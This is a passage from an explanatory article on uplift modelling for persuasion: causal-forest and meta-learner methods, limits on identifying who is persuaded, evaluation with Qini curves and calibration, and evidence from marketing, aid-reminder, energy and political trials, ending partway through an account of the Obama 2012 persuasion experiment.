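Two newer methods reduce the noise by adding predictions of the outcome. The DR-learner, for "doubly robust", starts from the two-model estimate and applies the weights only to the models' errors. Its estimates are right on average if either the outcome models or the chances of treatment are correct, and an experimenter who set the chances knows they are correct. The R-learner, which *TLRNet* (2026) also describes, models both the outcome and the chance of treatment. It then estimates how strongly the difference between actual and predicted outcomes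 is related to the difference between actual treatment and its predicted chance.

These methods suit experiments with unequal chances of treatment and, with more caution, records from non-randomised campaigns. For those records, the analyst has to estimate e(x) and assume that the recorded characteristics capture everything that affected both who got the message and how they would have acted. If receptionists texted the patients who seemed most worried about flu but didn't record that worry, weighting can't correct for it. The methods also need both reminded and unreminded patients of every kind. If the clinic always texts people over 80, the analyst can't tell from its records what they would do without a text.

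### Causal forests and honest splitting

A causal tree divides people into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is over 65, chosen to make the estimated effect differ as much as possible between the groups. A causal forest averages the results of many such trees. Searching through many possible questions turns up some groups whose estimated effects differ only by chance. If the reminder worked equally well on everyone, the estimates might still show a larger effect for patients born in March, and checking against the same data would seem to confirm this.

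Honest splitting avoids this by using different people to choose the groups and to estimate their effects. Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, proposed it for single trees, and Wager and Athey extended it to forests:

1. Draw a random subsample of patients and divide it into halves.
2. Use the outcomes in one half to choose the questions, stopping before the groups get too small.
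3. In each final group, use only the other half to subtract the unreminded patients' vaccination rate from the reminded patients' rate.
4. Repeat this with many new subsamples, and average the estimates for each kind of patient.

If patients born in March did well by luck in the first half, those in the second half are unlikely to have had the same luck. Wager and Athey also show how to calculate confidence intervals for the forest's estimates, which is hard to do with many other methods.

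They argue that honesty wastes no data in a forest, because each patient helps to choose the groups in some trees and to estimate effects in others. But *Honesty in Causal Forests* (Hou and Fernández-Loría, 2025) compared forests with and without honest splitting on about 7,000 partly simulated datasets, and found that honest forests needed up to 27% more data for the same accuracy where effects varied strongly and were easy to detect. Where the variation was hardest to detect, honest forests needed about 7% less data.

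Honest splitting is a reasonable default for persuasion because messages usually have small effects, and analysts need it for confidence intervals anyway. But Hou and Fernández-Loría add that a forest may be the wrong tool when variation in the effects is that hard to detect. The financial aid experiment supports this, since the forest's estimates were noisy and exaggerated the differences between students, and a much simpler model was better at selecting whom to remind. That model predicted each student's chance of filing without a reminder, then assumed that a reminder multiplied everyone's odds by the same amount. This assumption gives the largest effects to people whose chance is near 50%. It happened to suit the students, but in the clinic's trial it would rank group C first.

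### Which method to use

Künzel and colleagues recommend the X-learner unless there is good reason to think the treatment has no effect on most people. It was not always the best method in their simulations, but it was never the worst. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) cites later simulations in support of both the X-learner and the R-learner.

Results on real data are less consistent. Rößler, Guse and Schoder (2022) report in *The Best of Two Worlds* that methods built to estimate effects directly, such as causal forests, typically beat the two-model approach, but that no method is best on every dataset. The choice also matters less with plenty of data and few characteristics. Künzel and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on 229,461 Michigan voters, some of whom received a letter urging them to vote. With only seven characteristics per voter, the single-model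 and two-model estimates had a correlation of 0.99. The methods diverged when the researchers simulated smaller samples. An organisation with a modest trial should therefore try several methods, including a very simple one, and choose between them with a held-out test.

### How many people the reminder persuaded

Even a perfect experiment does not reveal how many individuals a message persuaded. Suppose that the clinic's figures for group B are exact, so that 10% get vaccinated without a reminder and 14% with one. Since the average effect is the share persuaded minus the share put off, many pairs of numbers fit a 4-point effect, and these are the two extremes:

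| Kind of person in group B | If the reminder puts nobody off | If it puts off as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Acts only if reminded | 4% | 14% |
| Acts anyway | 10% | 0% |
| Never acts | 86% | 76% |
| Put off by the reminder | 0% | 10% |

Both columns produce exactly the same trial results. The share persuaded cannot be below 4%, because nothing else could raise the rate by 4 points. It cannot be above 14%, because everyone whom the reminder persuades gets vaccinated when reminded, and only 14% do. If p₀ and p₁ are the rates without and with the reminder, the general rule, which Verhelst, Mercier and colleagues (2022), in *Partial counterfactual identification and uplift modeling*, apply to customers leaving a phone company, is:

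max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share persuaded ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

A bigger trial would measure p₀ and p₁ more precisely but would not narrow this range. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) explains that randomisation provides no information about how a person's two potential outcomes are related. In group A, where the average effect is zero, the reminder could still be persuading 5% of patients and putting off another 5%.

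More informative records can narrow the range, as *What's the Harm?* shows. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients in group B have a standing appointment, and that 95 of those 100 get vaccinated if all are sent a reminder and 95 if none are. Among the other 900, 45 get vaccinated with a reminder and 5 without one. The reminder persuades between 40 and 45 of the 900, and at most 5 of the 100. The range for the whole group shrinks from 4–14% to 4–5%, because the records identify most of the people who would have been vaccinated anyway.

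The alternative is to add an assumption. Jun and Lee assume that a message puts nobody off, which fixes the share persuaded in group B at 4%. They prefer to report the "persuasion rate", the share persuaded among those who would not otherwise have acted, which is 4/90 or 4.4%. For group C their formula gives −3/70. A share cannot be negative, so either the reminder put some people off or the 3-point fall was chance. Verhelst and colleagues suggest treating the two potential outcomes as independent among people with the same characteristics. In group B that gives 0.90 × 0.14, or 12.6%, about three times the 4% from Jun and Lee's assumption. Independence also implies that patients who would go anyway are no more likely than the rest to go after a reminder, which is hard to believe.

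This limits what the clinic can say about a named patient. Suppose that Ana, the patient from the first example, belongs to group B. Before the clinic texts anyone, the chance that she would get vaccinated only if reminded is between 4% and 14%. Calling everyone in the group "persuadable" would be wrong about at least 86% of them, even though it is the best group to text. If Ana gets the reminder and is then vaccinated, the chance that the reminder persuaded her is between 29% (4/14) and 100%. The clinic can still use the trial to say that texting 100 patients like her leads to about four more vaccinations.

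## Checking whether the ranking is real

A clinic can check an ordinary forecast against what happens. If a model gives Ana and a thousand patients like her a 14% chance of getting vaccinated, the clinic can count how many do. But if an uplift model estimates that a reminder raises Ana's chance by 4 points, the clinic can't check that estimate the same way, because it never observes the reminder's effect on her. *Improving uplift model evaluation on RCT data* (Bokelmann and Lessmann, 2022) explains that this rules out the usual accuracy scores, which compare each prediction with a known answer.

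Analysts can score a model against a stand-in for the missing answer, such as the weighted outcomes of +2, −2 and 0 from the clinic's trial, but noise makes the scores unreliable. For group B, the correct estimate of 4 points has an average squared error of 0.4784 against these values, and a wrong estimate of zero has an error of 0.48. With 1,000 test patients, the wrong estimate would score better nearly one time in five.

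Most checks therefore compare groups of people in a held-out test, meaning randomised data that played no part in building the model.

### The uplift curve

An uplift curve shows the total gain from treating people in the order a model ranks them. *Task-specific experimental design for treatment effect estimation* (2023) gives a recipe, which for the clinic would be:

1. Sort the held-out patients from the highest estimated effect to the lowest.
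2. Take the top tenth, and subtract the unreminded patients' vaccination rate from the reminded patients' rate.
3. Multiply the result by the share of patients taken, to get extra vaccinations per 100 patients in the population.
4. Repeat for the top fifth, the top three tenths and so on, up to everyone.

Suppose the clinic repeats its trial on new patients and finds the same effects as before: 4 points for group B (30% of patients), 0 for A (60%) and −3 for C (10%). The table shows the extra vaccinations per 100 patients for four ways of ordering the list.

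| Share of patients texted | Uplift model (B, A, C) | Most likely to act first (C, B, A) | Least likely to act first (A, B, C) | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 1.20 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Qini coefficient | 0.56 | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0 |

The uplift model's curve climbs to 1.2 at 30%, when the clinic has texted everyone in group B. Texting a random 30% would gain only 0.27. The curve stays level while the clinic texts group A, then drops to 0.9 as it texts group C.

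The last row sums up each curve in one number. *Qini-based Uplift Regression* (2019) defines the Qini coefficient as the area between a model's curve and the straight line for random order. If G(u) is the gain from treating the top share u, the coefficient is

Q = ∫₀¹ [G(u) − u × G(1)] du

This score measures how much better the model does than random choice, averaged across all possible budgets. *Adapting Neural Networks for Uplift Models* (2020) points out that it can be negative. It is negative for a clinic that starts with the patients least likely to act.

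A Qini coefficient means little on its own. The scale of the Qini curve, as originally defined, depends on how many people are in the test, according to *Heteroscedasticity-aware stratified sampling to improve uplift modeling* (2024), so coefficients from two companies' tests may not be comparable. The paper also shows that the curve varies widely when researchers repeat an experiment. Bokelmann and Lessmann reduce this noise by first subtracting from each person's outcome the part that a separate model predicts from their characteristics. They estimate that this gives the same precision with about 10% less test data, which is useful but not enough to make up for a test that is far too small.

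### Rank-weighted average effects

The table's propensity ranking has a positive Qini coefficient even though the first texts sent under it reduce vaccinations. Texting group B later makes up for this loss, but a clinic that can afford to text only 10% of its patients would not get that benefit.

*Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues, 2021) places the Qini coefficient in a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to the top of the list. Each measure averages a ranking's lead, which is the average effect among the top share u minus the average effect in everyone. For the uplift model at 30%, the lead is 4 − 0.9 = 3.1 points. The Qini coefficient multiplies each lead by u before averaging, so it gives short lists little weight. Another measure, the AUTOC, weights all list lengths equally. On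 the clinic's figures, the AUTOC is 1.73 for the uplift model but −0.15 for the propensity ranking, which therefore fails this test despite passing the Qini test.

Yadlowsky and colleagues found a milder case of this in a dataset of online adverts, with 320,000 people held out for testing. They compared a causal forest, which estimated whom the adverts would bring to a website, with a model that predicted who would visit anyway. The forest scored 25% higher on the AUTOC, but the two were level on the Qini coefficient because the forest's advantage disappeared beyond the top tenth of the list. An organisation that knows its budget can avoid choosing between these measures by reading the uplift curve at that budget.

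Both measures are zero, apart from noise, if the ranking is unrelated to the effects. To test for this, the researchers randomly resample the test data thousands of times and recalculate the measure each time, which gives a confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the ranking may be no better than chance.

### Calibration by group

An uplift curve depends only on the order of the list. If the clinic's model had predicted effects of 40, 0 and −30 points for groups B, A and C, the curve would be the same. The order is enough when every text costs the same and the budget is fixed. A clinic deciding whether a £5 phone call is worth making also needs the size of the effect.

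In *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) check the ranking by sorting held-out people into five groups by predicted effect and measuring the actual average effect in each. They also estimate the slope relating real differences in effect to predicted ones. A slope of 1 means the predicted differences are the right size on average, and a slope of 0 means they are noise.

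They applied this to a trial that made small loans available in randomly chosen Moroccan villages. For the amount people borrowed, the slope was 0.24 with one prediction method and 0.39 with another, so the predicted differences were roughly two and a half to four times too large. The ranking was still informative, since with the first method, access to loans raised borrowing by about 2,700 dirhams in the top fifth of households and had no detectable effect in the bottom fifth.

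However, most of the predicted variation came from differences between villages, and much less came from households' own characteristics. Chernozhukov and colleagues conclude that it is very difficult to predict which individuals will take up or benefit from a loan. A list of "persuadable people" could likewise pass a held-out test by identifying the places where people are more persuadable, rather than the individuals who are.

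The researchers also advise against relying on one random split of the data between building and testing. A single split may be unrepresentative, and Rößler and colleagues note that uplift methods often perform differently even on different parts of the same dataset. An analyst who tries several splits may also settle on one that confirms what they expected. The researchers instead repeat the whole procedure on 100 splits and report the median result.

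### A fresh trial

Held-out patients from the original trial got the same text in the same flu season as the patients used to build the model, so a new trial is needed to test whether the ranking still works when the clinic uses it. The clinic could randomly divide new patients into two pools, text the model's top 30% in one and a random 30% in the other, then compare vaccination rates among all patients in each pool. If the earlier estimates are right, the rates will be about 10.2% and 9.3%. The clinic would need about 16,000 patients in each pool for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

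Besides a random list, which is easy to beat, the model should beat a simple rule, such as texting everyone over 65, and the options of texting everyone and texting nobody. To compare the model with a rule, the clinic can randomise only the patients who are on one list but not the other, because both plans treat everyone else the same way.

### How noise creates false persuadables

Suppose that a reminder raises every patient's chance of vaccination by exactly 1 point, so no patient is more persuadable than another. A model's estimates will still vary. If their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the tenth of patients with the highest estimates will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, or 1 + 1.75 × 2 = 4.5 points. The bottom tenth will average about −2.5 points, as if the reminder had made them less likely to get vaccinated. In a held-out test,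 both groups will show an effect of about 1 point.

Now suppose that true effects do vary, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the noise is the same. The top tenth will have an average estimated effect of about 4.9 points and an average true effect of 1.8. This list is valuable because its top tenth responds almost twice as strongly as the average patient, but before the held-out test it looks almost the same as the worthless list.

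Small groups make the problem worse. Rößler and colleagues describe how a decision tree can keep dividing people until a group contains only one treated person. If that person responds, the group's response rate with treatment is 100%.

### The cost of finding a difference

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why experiments large enough to measure an average effect are usually too small to show who responds most. Suppose the average effect is 1 point, made up of 0.75 points in one half of the population and 1.25 in the other. The difference between the halves is 0.5 points, half the size of the average effect. With N people and an outcome whose standard deviation is σ, the standard errors are:

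- 2σ/√N for the average effect, which compares two groups of N/2 people
- 4σ/√N for the difference, which compares four groups of N/4 people

The difference is half as large as the average effect and its standard error is twice as large, so the ratio of the difference to its standard error is a quarter of what it was for the average effect. Because precision grows only with the square root of the sample size, the researcher needs 16 times as many people to detect the difference as reliably. A clinic that would need about 33,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.9 points would need about 530,000 for the same chance of detecting a difference half that size.

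Gelman also calculates that a study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has a 10% chance of detecting the difference. When it does detect the difference, the estimate is on average more than three times the true value.

The factor of 16 assumes that effects vary only moderately. If the effects are 0.5 and 1.5 points, four times the sample is enough, and if they are 0 and 2 points, the original sample is enough. The clinic's invented example is an easy case because the reminder helps only group B, and an analyst planning a real trial shouldn't count on that. Machine learning may also miss real differences when there are many characteristics and the sample is small, according to *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022). A failure to find persuadable people therefore does not prove that everyone responds alike.

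### Many comparisons and missing answers

Researchers often look for effects in subgroups, despite the risk of false findings. Chernozhukov and colleagues found that 40% of 189 randomised experiments in leading economics journals reported results for at least one subgroup. In some datasets they reanalysed, simple splits seemed to show differences between subgroups that their procedure could not detect.

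Another mistake, described on the research methods blog Data Colada, is to conclude that two groups differ because an effect is statistically significant in one but not the other. Suppose a text message raises vaccination by 2 percentage points among women and 1.5 among men, each with a standard error of 0.9. Only the effect on women is significant, but the difference between the two effects is 0.5 points with a standard error of about 1.3, which is no evidence that women are more persuadable.

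Randomly assigned groups can stop being comparable when some people don't answer the follow-up survey. In *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded*, Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers (2013) studied 56,000 Wisconsin voters whom a liberal organisation had randomly assigned to different combinations of visits, calls and post supporting Barack Obama, or to no contact. Only 12,442 completed the survey. Those assigned a visit were 3.9 percentage points less likely to respond if they had never voted before, but 2.9 points more likely if they had voted in four earlier elections. As a result, 63.4% of the respondents assigned a visit had voted in 2006, compared with 60.0% of the other respondents, although the full groups had been well matched at the start.

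Dropout like this can make an ineffective message appear to work. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients get vaccinated whether or not a clinic texts them. If the text annoys 100 unvaccinated patients so much that they ignore the follow-up survey, the vaccination rate among those who reply is 100/900, or 11.1%. The text then seems to have raised vaccination by 1.1 percentage points. If it annoys mainly young people, they will look like the persuadable group. A response rate that differs between the treated and untreated people in a group is the warning sign. Where possible, the clinic should use vaccination records, which cover everyone.

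### New messages, topics and times

A ranking can pass a held-out test and still fail elsewhere. Yadlowsky and colleagues analyzed two large American trials of intensive blood-pressure treatment, with about 9,100 and 4,500 patients. They tested five rules for choosing which patients to treat. Some rules were developed on one trial and tested on the other, and the rest came from established risk scores. None ranked patients significantly better than chance in either trial, although earlier research had reported that some patients in these trials benefited predictably more. The researchers could not tell whether the treatment's effects hardly varied between patients or the trials were too small to detect the variation. Blood pressure is also more stable than opinion, so there is little reason to assume that a ranking built on one political message will hold for the next.

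*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that provide a test across topics. People used an AI writing system, also called the As-If Machine, to write stories about how a policy risk might affect their own lives. One experiment (1,007 people) was about cuts to science funding, and the other (894 people) was about a cyberattack on satellites. Control groups either read an expert's story about the issue or used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The researchers measured how close the risk felt and what people thought about the policy.

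They then fitted eight causal forests, one for each combination of topic, outcome and control group, with between 564 and 644 people in each. They summarised each forest by how much the effect changed with each characteristic, such as age, income or attitude to AI. Of the 120 results, nine passed the usual 5% threshold, compared with about six expected by chance if no characteristic mattered.

Only familiarity with the issue remained significant after correction for the number of tests. People who already knew more about the topic showed a smaller change in how close the risk felt. For each additional standard deviation of familiarity, the effect was 0.36 standard deviations smaller for science funding and 0.27 smaller for satellites. This result is fairly convincing because it appeared in both experiments, but it held only in comparison with unrelated writing. Compared with the expert's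 story, the reductions were 0.09 and 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. No characteristic reliably predicted whose policy views would change, which is what a campaign would want to know.

The results for personal distress, a measure of how upset people get in tense situations, show the danger of acting on one experiment. The effect on closeness was smaller for easily distressed people in the science experiment but larger for them in the satellite experiment. This reversal appeared against both control groups, and one result in each experiment passed the 5% threshold before correction. A campaign with only one of the two datasets could have used distress to choose whom to approach, while the other dataset supported approaching the opposite people. The results for age were more consistent. Compared with unrelated writing, the effect on closeness was smaller for older people by the same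 amount in both experiments, so the age difference deserves a proper test even though it did not pass the threshold after correction.

The experiments were too small to establish much about individual differences. Ashkinaze and colleagues planned for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. A difference in effect between two equal halves of the sample would have to be about 0.46 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected, which is larger than the average effect on science-funding attitudes. Some forests also included details such as the length of the story, which nobody can know when choosing whom to approach.

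### Judging someone else's claim

1. **Comparison:** Did chance decide who got the message, and what did the others get instead?
2. **Held-out data:** Did the analyst test the final ranking on people who played no part in building it or choosing its settings?
3. **Gain:** At the budget you would use, how many extra outcomes does the list produce per 100 people, and how wide is the confidence interval?
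4. **Rivals:** Does the list beat a random list, a simple rule and contacting everyone?
5. **Calibration:** Do the predicted effects match the measured effects in each part of the list?
6. **Number of attempts:** How many groups, characteristics and models did the analyst try, and which did they name in advance?
7. **Dropout:** Within each group, did treated and untreated people respond to the follow-up at the same rate?
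8. **Transfer:** Has the ranking worked for another message, on another topic or at a later date?
9. **Timing:** Does the ranking use only facts that you would know before contacting anyone?

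## Results from targeted marketing and public-service messages

Phone companies, energy suppliers and colleges have tried choosing whom to contact by estimated response to a message. In published tests, this usually beats contacting the same number of people at random, but it beats a well-chosen simple rule less often. Most of these tests evaluate the ranking on held-out data from the same randomised trial used to build it, so they cover the same message at the same time. Only a few studies have tried the ranking in a new campaign.

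### Customers who are about to leave

Companies that sell subscriptions often predict which customers will leave and send those customers an offer. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, compared this practice with targeting the customers whose risk of leaving would fall most if they received the offer. The data came from two field experiments. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal messages, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. Ascarza used the companies' records to model who responded, then calculated how well each targeting method would have worked.

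The committee that gave "Retention Futility" a prize reported in the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility* (2023) that choosing which customers to contact by their estimated response, instead of their risk of leaving, lowered the rate of leaving by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, contacting the customers most likely to leave drove more of them away.

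In another experiment, involving 65,000 customers, a South American phone company recommended better-suited plans to some of them, expecting this to make them stay longer. Over the next three months, 10% of those customers left, compared with 6% of those who got no recommendation. Leaving aside chance, the recommendation must have driven away at least 4 in every 100 customers who received it. In Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*, Ascarza calls the message a "wake-up call" that made some people notice how much they were spending.

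Customers were most likely to leave if their phone use was falling or erratic, or if they often went well over their allowance. But people whose use is falling may well leave without any recommendation, so their high risk of leaving doesn't show that the company should avoid sending them one.

### Reminders to renew financial aid

The New York financial aid experiment tested messages that did not seem to discourage anyone. Over 53,000 community college students took part in 2017 and 2018, some evidently in both years. None had renewed their federal aid application by February, and the priority deadline was 30 June. The control group got the college's usual emails. The others also got texts and emails that stressed what they stood to lose and encouraged them to make and commit to a plan.

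In 2017, the colleges sent the extra reminders to a random half of the students. Athey and colleagues found that this raised the share who applied on time by 6.4 percentage points, from 37% to 43%. In 2018, about 86% of 40,638 students got reminders, which raised the share by 12.1 points, from 38% to 50%.

The causal forest predicted effects that ranged across students from roughly 0 to 15 points in 2017 and 5 to 20 points in 2018. It exaggerated the differences between students (its calibration slope in held-out tests was between 0.55 and 0.79), but the true differences were still large enough to matter. In 2018, the quarter of students with the lowest predicted effects gained about 7 points less than the rest.

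Students who had dropped out by the time the reminders arrived gained less than those who were still enrolled. Enrollment status alone divided students into high and low responders about as well as the forest did. The students who gained most had a middling chance of applying on time without a reminder, and those with a low chance gained least. The forest also relied heavily on age, grades and course credits, but the researchers' measure of importance doesn't show whether, for example, older students gained more or less than younger ones.

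The researchers then estimated how much of the benefit the colleges would have kept in 2017 if they had reminded only half the students, chosen using information available before the semester.

| How the colleges choose half the students | Share of the full benefit kept | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model that favours a middling chance of applying | About 75% | 67–84% |
| Highest effects predicted by the causal forest | About 68% | 60–77% |
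| At random | 50% | – |
| Least likely to apply | Less than a third | – |

If half the students account for 75% of an average effect of 6.4 points, a reminder raises their on-time application rate by about 9.6 points and everyone else's by 3.2. This difference alone doesn't justify skipping the less responsive half. For every 10,000 students, skipping them would spare 5,000 people some texts and emails but lead to about 160 fewer on-time applications. Athey and colleagues accept that targeting has limited value when reminders are this cheap and do no apparent harm. Targeting would be worth more if the colleges were paying advisers to call students, though the students who respond to a text may not be the ones who respond to a call.

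Choosing students by their estimated response could also be unfair, because it would pass over many of those least likely to apply for aid. Athey and colleagues suggest that a college could give those students extra weight when choosing whom to remind. It could also use the estimates to identify students the reminders don't help, then design something better for them.

### When a simple rule does as well

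Since 2011, the American energy company Eversource has sent some households regular reports comparing their electricity use with that of similar neighbours. In *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment*, Knittel and Stolper (2025) analysed 15 rounds of this programme, which covered 902,581 households and randomly assigned about 82% of them to receive the reports. The reports cut electricity use by an average of 9 kilowatt-hours a month, or 1%, but a causal forest predicted cuts ranging from about 1 to 33 kilowatt-hours a month across households.

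The researchers estimated that sending reports only where the predicted benefit to society exceeded the cost of sending them would have produced three to five times the net benefit of the actual programme. They based this estimate on households held out for testing.

Such a large multiple can occur even when targeting saves no extra energy. Suppose each report costs £1 and produces benefits of £1.70 in half of households and 50p in the rest. Sending reports to everyone yields an average net benefit of 10p per household. Sending them only to the first half avoids the reports that cost more than they achieve, which raises the average across all households to 35p, three and a half times as much, although total energy savings fall by almost a quarter.

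A much simpler model, based only on each household's past electricity use, was competitive with the forest in every test, and the forest's lead over it was not statistically significant. Regression models with more variables did worse, especially when the researchers built them on earlier rounds of the programme and tested them on later ones.

Past electricity use works well here because households that use a lot have more to cut. But in Ascarza's experiments, the risk of leaving was a poor guide to the effect of an offer, so the usual rule did badly. An organisation still needs a randomised trial to find out whether a simple rule is good enough, but it may not need a complicated model afterwards.

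The choice of method can matter as much as the decision to estimate effects at all. Hitsch and Misra (2018), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Optimal Targeting Policy Evaluation*, compared ways of choosing who should receive a retailer's catalogue. Methods that estimate the catalogue's effect on spending directly, such as causal forests, usually did better than those that predict spending with and without a catalogue and subtract. Targeting customers with a good model of how much they would spend also often earned more than the subtraction methods, so a company could earn less after switching to a weak uplift model.

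### When the market changes

Hitsch and Misra also tested their methods on data collected a year after the data used to build them. The direct methods still usually performed better, which is encouraging for a company that plans to mail similar catalogues to similar customers.

New customers may be harder to predict. Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis (2020), in *Targeting Prospective Customers*, ran two large field experiments on promotions meant to attract them. They applied seven machine-learning methods to data from the first experiment, and each method produced a plan for targeting the promotions. In the second experiment, they tested all seven plans alongside plans that treated everyone the same.

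When the training data were ideal, the best methods were those that fit a general model of how people respond. They did better than methods that rely on the most similar past cases, and better than methods that sort people into classes. But their lead vanished when the data had any of four common faults:

- **Different people:** the new prospects are older, say, than those in the first experiment.
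- **Different responses:** the same kind of person now reacts differently, perhaps because a competitor has cut its prices.
- **Coarse records:** the company has averages for a neighbourhood instead of facts about each household.
- **Unbalanced data:** some kinds of case are much rarer than others.

Simester and colleagues explain that the model-based methods benefit more from good data, so their performance can fall further when the data get worse. A company that chooses a method by testing it on held-out data from the original experiment may therefore pick one whose advantage disappears in use. Keeping a small random control group in every campaign would let the company see when the ranking has stopped working.

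### Repeated campaigns

A company that keeps a control group in every campaign also learns whether the same people respond repeatedly. In *Learning from Many Experiments*, Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) studied 140 text-message campaigns that a Middle Eastern phone company ran over 96 weeks, with data on about 580,000 customers. Each week the company chose which campaigns to run, identified eligible customers and randomly left some of them out.

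About two-thirds of the variation in effects came from lasting differences between customers that their recorded characteristics did not explain. The design and timing of the offer mattered much less. This supports the view that persuadability is partly a trait of the person, at least when one company sends offers by text. The estimate depends on a statistical model, because most customers' histories are too patchy to measure each person's response separately. Some responsive customers may also simply be good at spotting bargains, which would not help predict how they would react to a political argument or a charity appeal.

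In a held-out test, contacting only customers with a positive predicted effect raised revenue modestly on average and required contacting far fewer people. The gain exceeded 10% for some campaigns. It was larger for campaigns that tried to bring customers back or sell them another service, and for those that split customers more evenly between treatment and control. Around 80% of the improvement came from what the model had learned about each customer's responsiveness in earlier experiments. An organisation approaching strangers would not have that information.

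Customers also responded less as they received more texts, and recovered only slowly, so a company that always contacts its most responsive customers will tire them out first. Repetition doesn't always weaken the response. The home energy reports cut electricity use by 1.5% in their third year, compared with 1% over the whole period that Knittel and Stolper studied. Households may need time to change their habits or replace old appliances, whereas an offer of phone credit is much the same each time.

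Companies can also make experiments cheaper by choosing carefully whom to include. Chen, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) concentrate on the customers whose responses would most improve the company's decisions. In two applications, their method raised the profit from targeting by 5% to 10% compared with other methods. It could also match the other methods' results with up to 97% fewer people in the experiment.

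### Choosing the message

Everything so far concerns selection, whereas Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Targeting?*, tested tailoring with data from two trials of text reminders about flu vaccination. One trial randomly assigned 689,693 people to one of 22 reminders to get vaccinated at Walmart, or to no reminder. The other randomly assigned 74,811 patients with appointments at two American health systems to one of 19 reminders, or to none. Shchetkina and Berman used 70% of the data to build five models that choose a message for each person, then tested the models on the other 30%.

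| Trial | Vaccinated with the best single reminder | Vaccinated with the best tailored plan | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | 31.2% | 32.2% | 3% |
| Health systems | 31.5% | 35.6% | 13% |

The larger gain is promising but uncertain. The two rates in the health systems trial have standard errors of 1.4 and 1.8 points, and the other four models gained between 3% and 11%. Choosing the best of five models after seeing the test results also tends to overstate its gain.

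Tailoring can't help when one message is best for everybody, even if some people respond to it far more than others. Shchetkina and Berman add that when the best message varies from person to person, the differences in effect must be large enough to make up for mistakes in predicting who should get which. They estimate that the Walmart trial offered less scope for tailoring, which may explain its smaller gain.

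Results from pricing are just as mixed, though a lower price isn't purely persuasion, because it changes the deal. In a second experiment, Dubé and Misra found that personalised prices raised profits by over 10% compared with the best single price, but Shchetkina and Berman point out that this advantage falls within the margin of error. Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal, in *Optimal Price Targeting*, used supermarket records to compare machine-learning methods with giving everyone the same coupon, and their results ranged from a 30.7% loss to a 14.9% gain. When a software company tested free subscriptions lasting 7, 14 or 30 days, giving everyone 7 days worked better than using a causal forest to choose each person's trial length.

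### Which results become public

Companies have little reason to publish results from a targeting model that failed. Rößler and colleagues mention that the travel site Booking.com used targeting to rescue an unprofitable promotion, and that the music service Spotify used it to increase customers' engagement by 28%. But they report that businesses rarely use these methods, partly because the results are unreliable and partly because many doubt that the methods improve on ordinary response models. The published successes probably come from organisations with unusually good data and analysts, and from the campaigns where targeting helped most.

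Knittel and Stolper cite research by the economist Hunt Allcott showing that the first ten trials of the home energy reports significantly overstated how well the reports would work in the next hundred trials. The early trials measured the average effect, which is much easier to estimate than differences between people.

The advertising company Criteo has released data on about 14 million people from trials in which it withheld adverts from a random minority. Researchers often use this dataset as a benchmark, which lets them compare methods without relying on a company's own account. Because Criteo disguised the personal characteristics, researchers can test whether one method ranks people better than another, but they cannot learn what kind of person responds to adverts. A method that does well on this dataset may still do badly with a few thousand patients or voters.

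Marketers can also measure their results more directly than most people who try to change opinions. A phone company knows which customers left, including those in the control group, and an energy company reads every meter. Beliefs leave no such record, so researchers have to rely on surveys, where some people drop out and answers can be unstable.

A purchase doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed. A customer who tops up a phone to get free credit may think no better of the company, and a student who applies for aid after a reminder probably already wanted the money. Many of the messages in these trials prompted people to do something they already had reason to do. Persuading someone to drop an opinion is a different task, and different people may respond to it.

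## Results from political campaigns

Predicting who will respond is harder in elections than in marketing, partly because the ballot is secret. A campaign can look up who voted, but not whom they voted for. Hersh (2015), in *Persuadable Voters in the Eyes of the Persuaders*, argues that American campaigns also lack the information to identify persuadable voters in advance. In some states, public records show who is likely to be a loyal supporter, so campaigns know whom to remind to vote. Political psychologists identify persuadable people by their political knowledge, their values and whether their views on different issues pull them towards different parties, but campaigns don't know these things about most voters. Hersh concludes that campaign databases contain no group of voters who are predictably and consistently persuadable.

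A randomised trial might still reveal a group of persuadable people, even if no single record shows who they are. Barack Obama's re-election campaign had already tried this in 2012.

### The Obama campaign's persuasion score

Nickerson's *Persuasion and Persistence* describes the trial. The campaign paired 750,000 registered voters in 19 states who had working landlines, matching them on up to 13 characteristics, and randomly chose one person in each pair to receive a call. In January and February 2012, volunteers tried 345,481 numbers and completed 54,649 calls. They asked whom the voter supported and, unless the voter was already certain, talked about Obama's plans for the middle class. A call centre whose staff did not know about the experiment surveyed 18,554 people from both groups two to five days after the volunteers' attempts.

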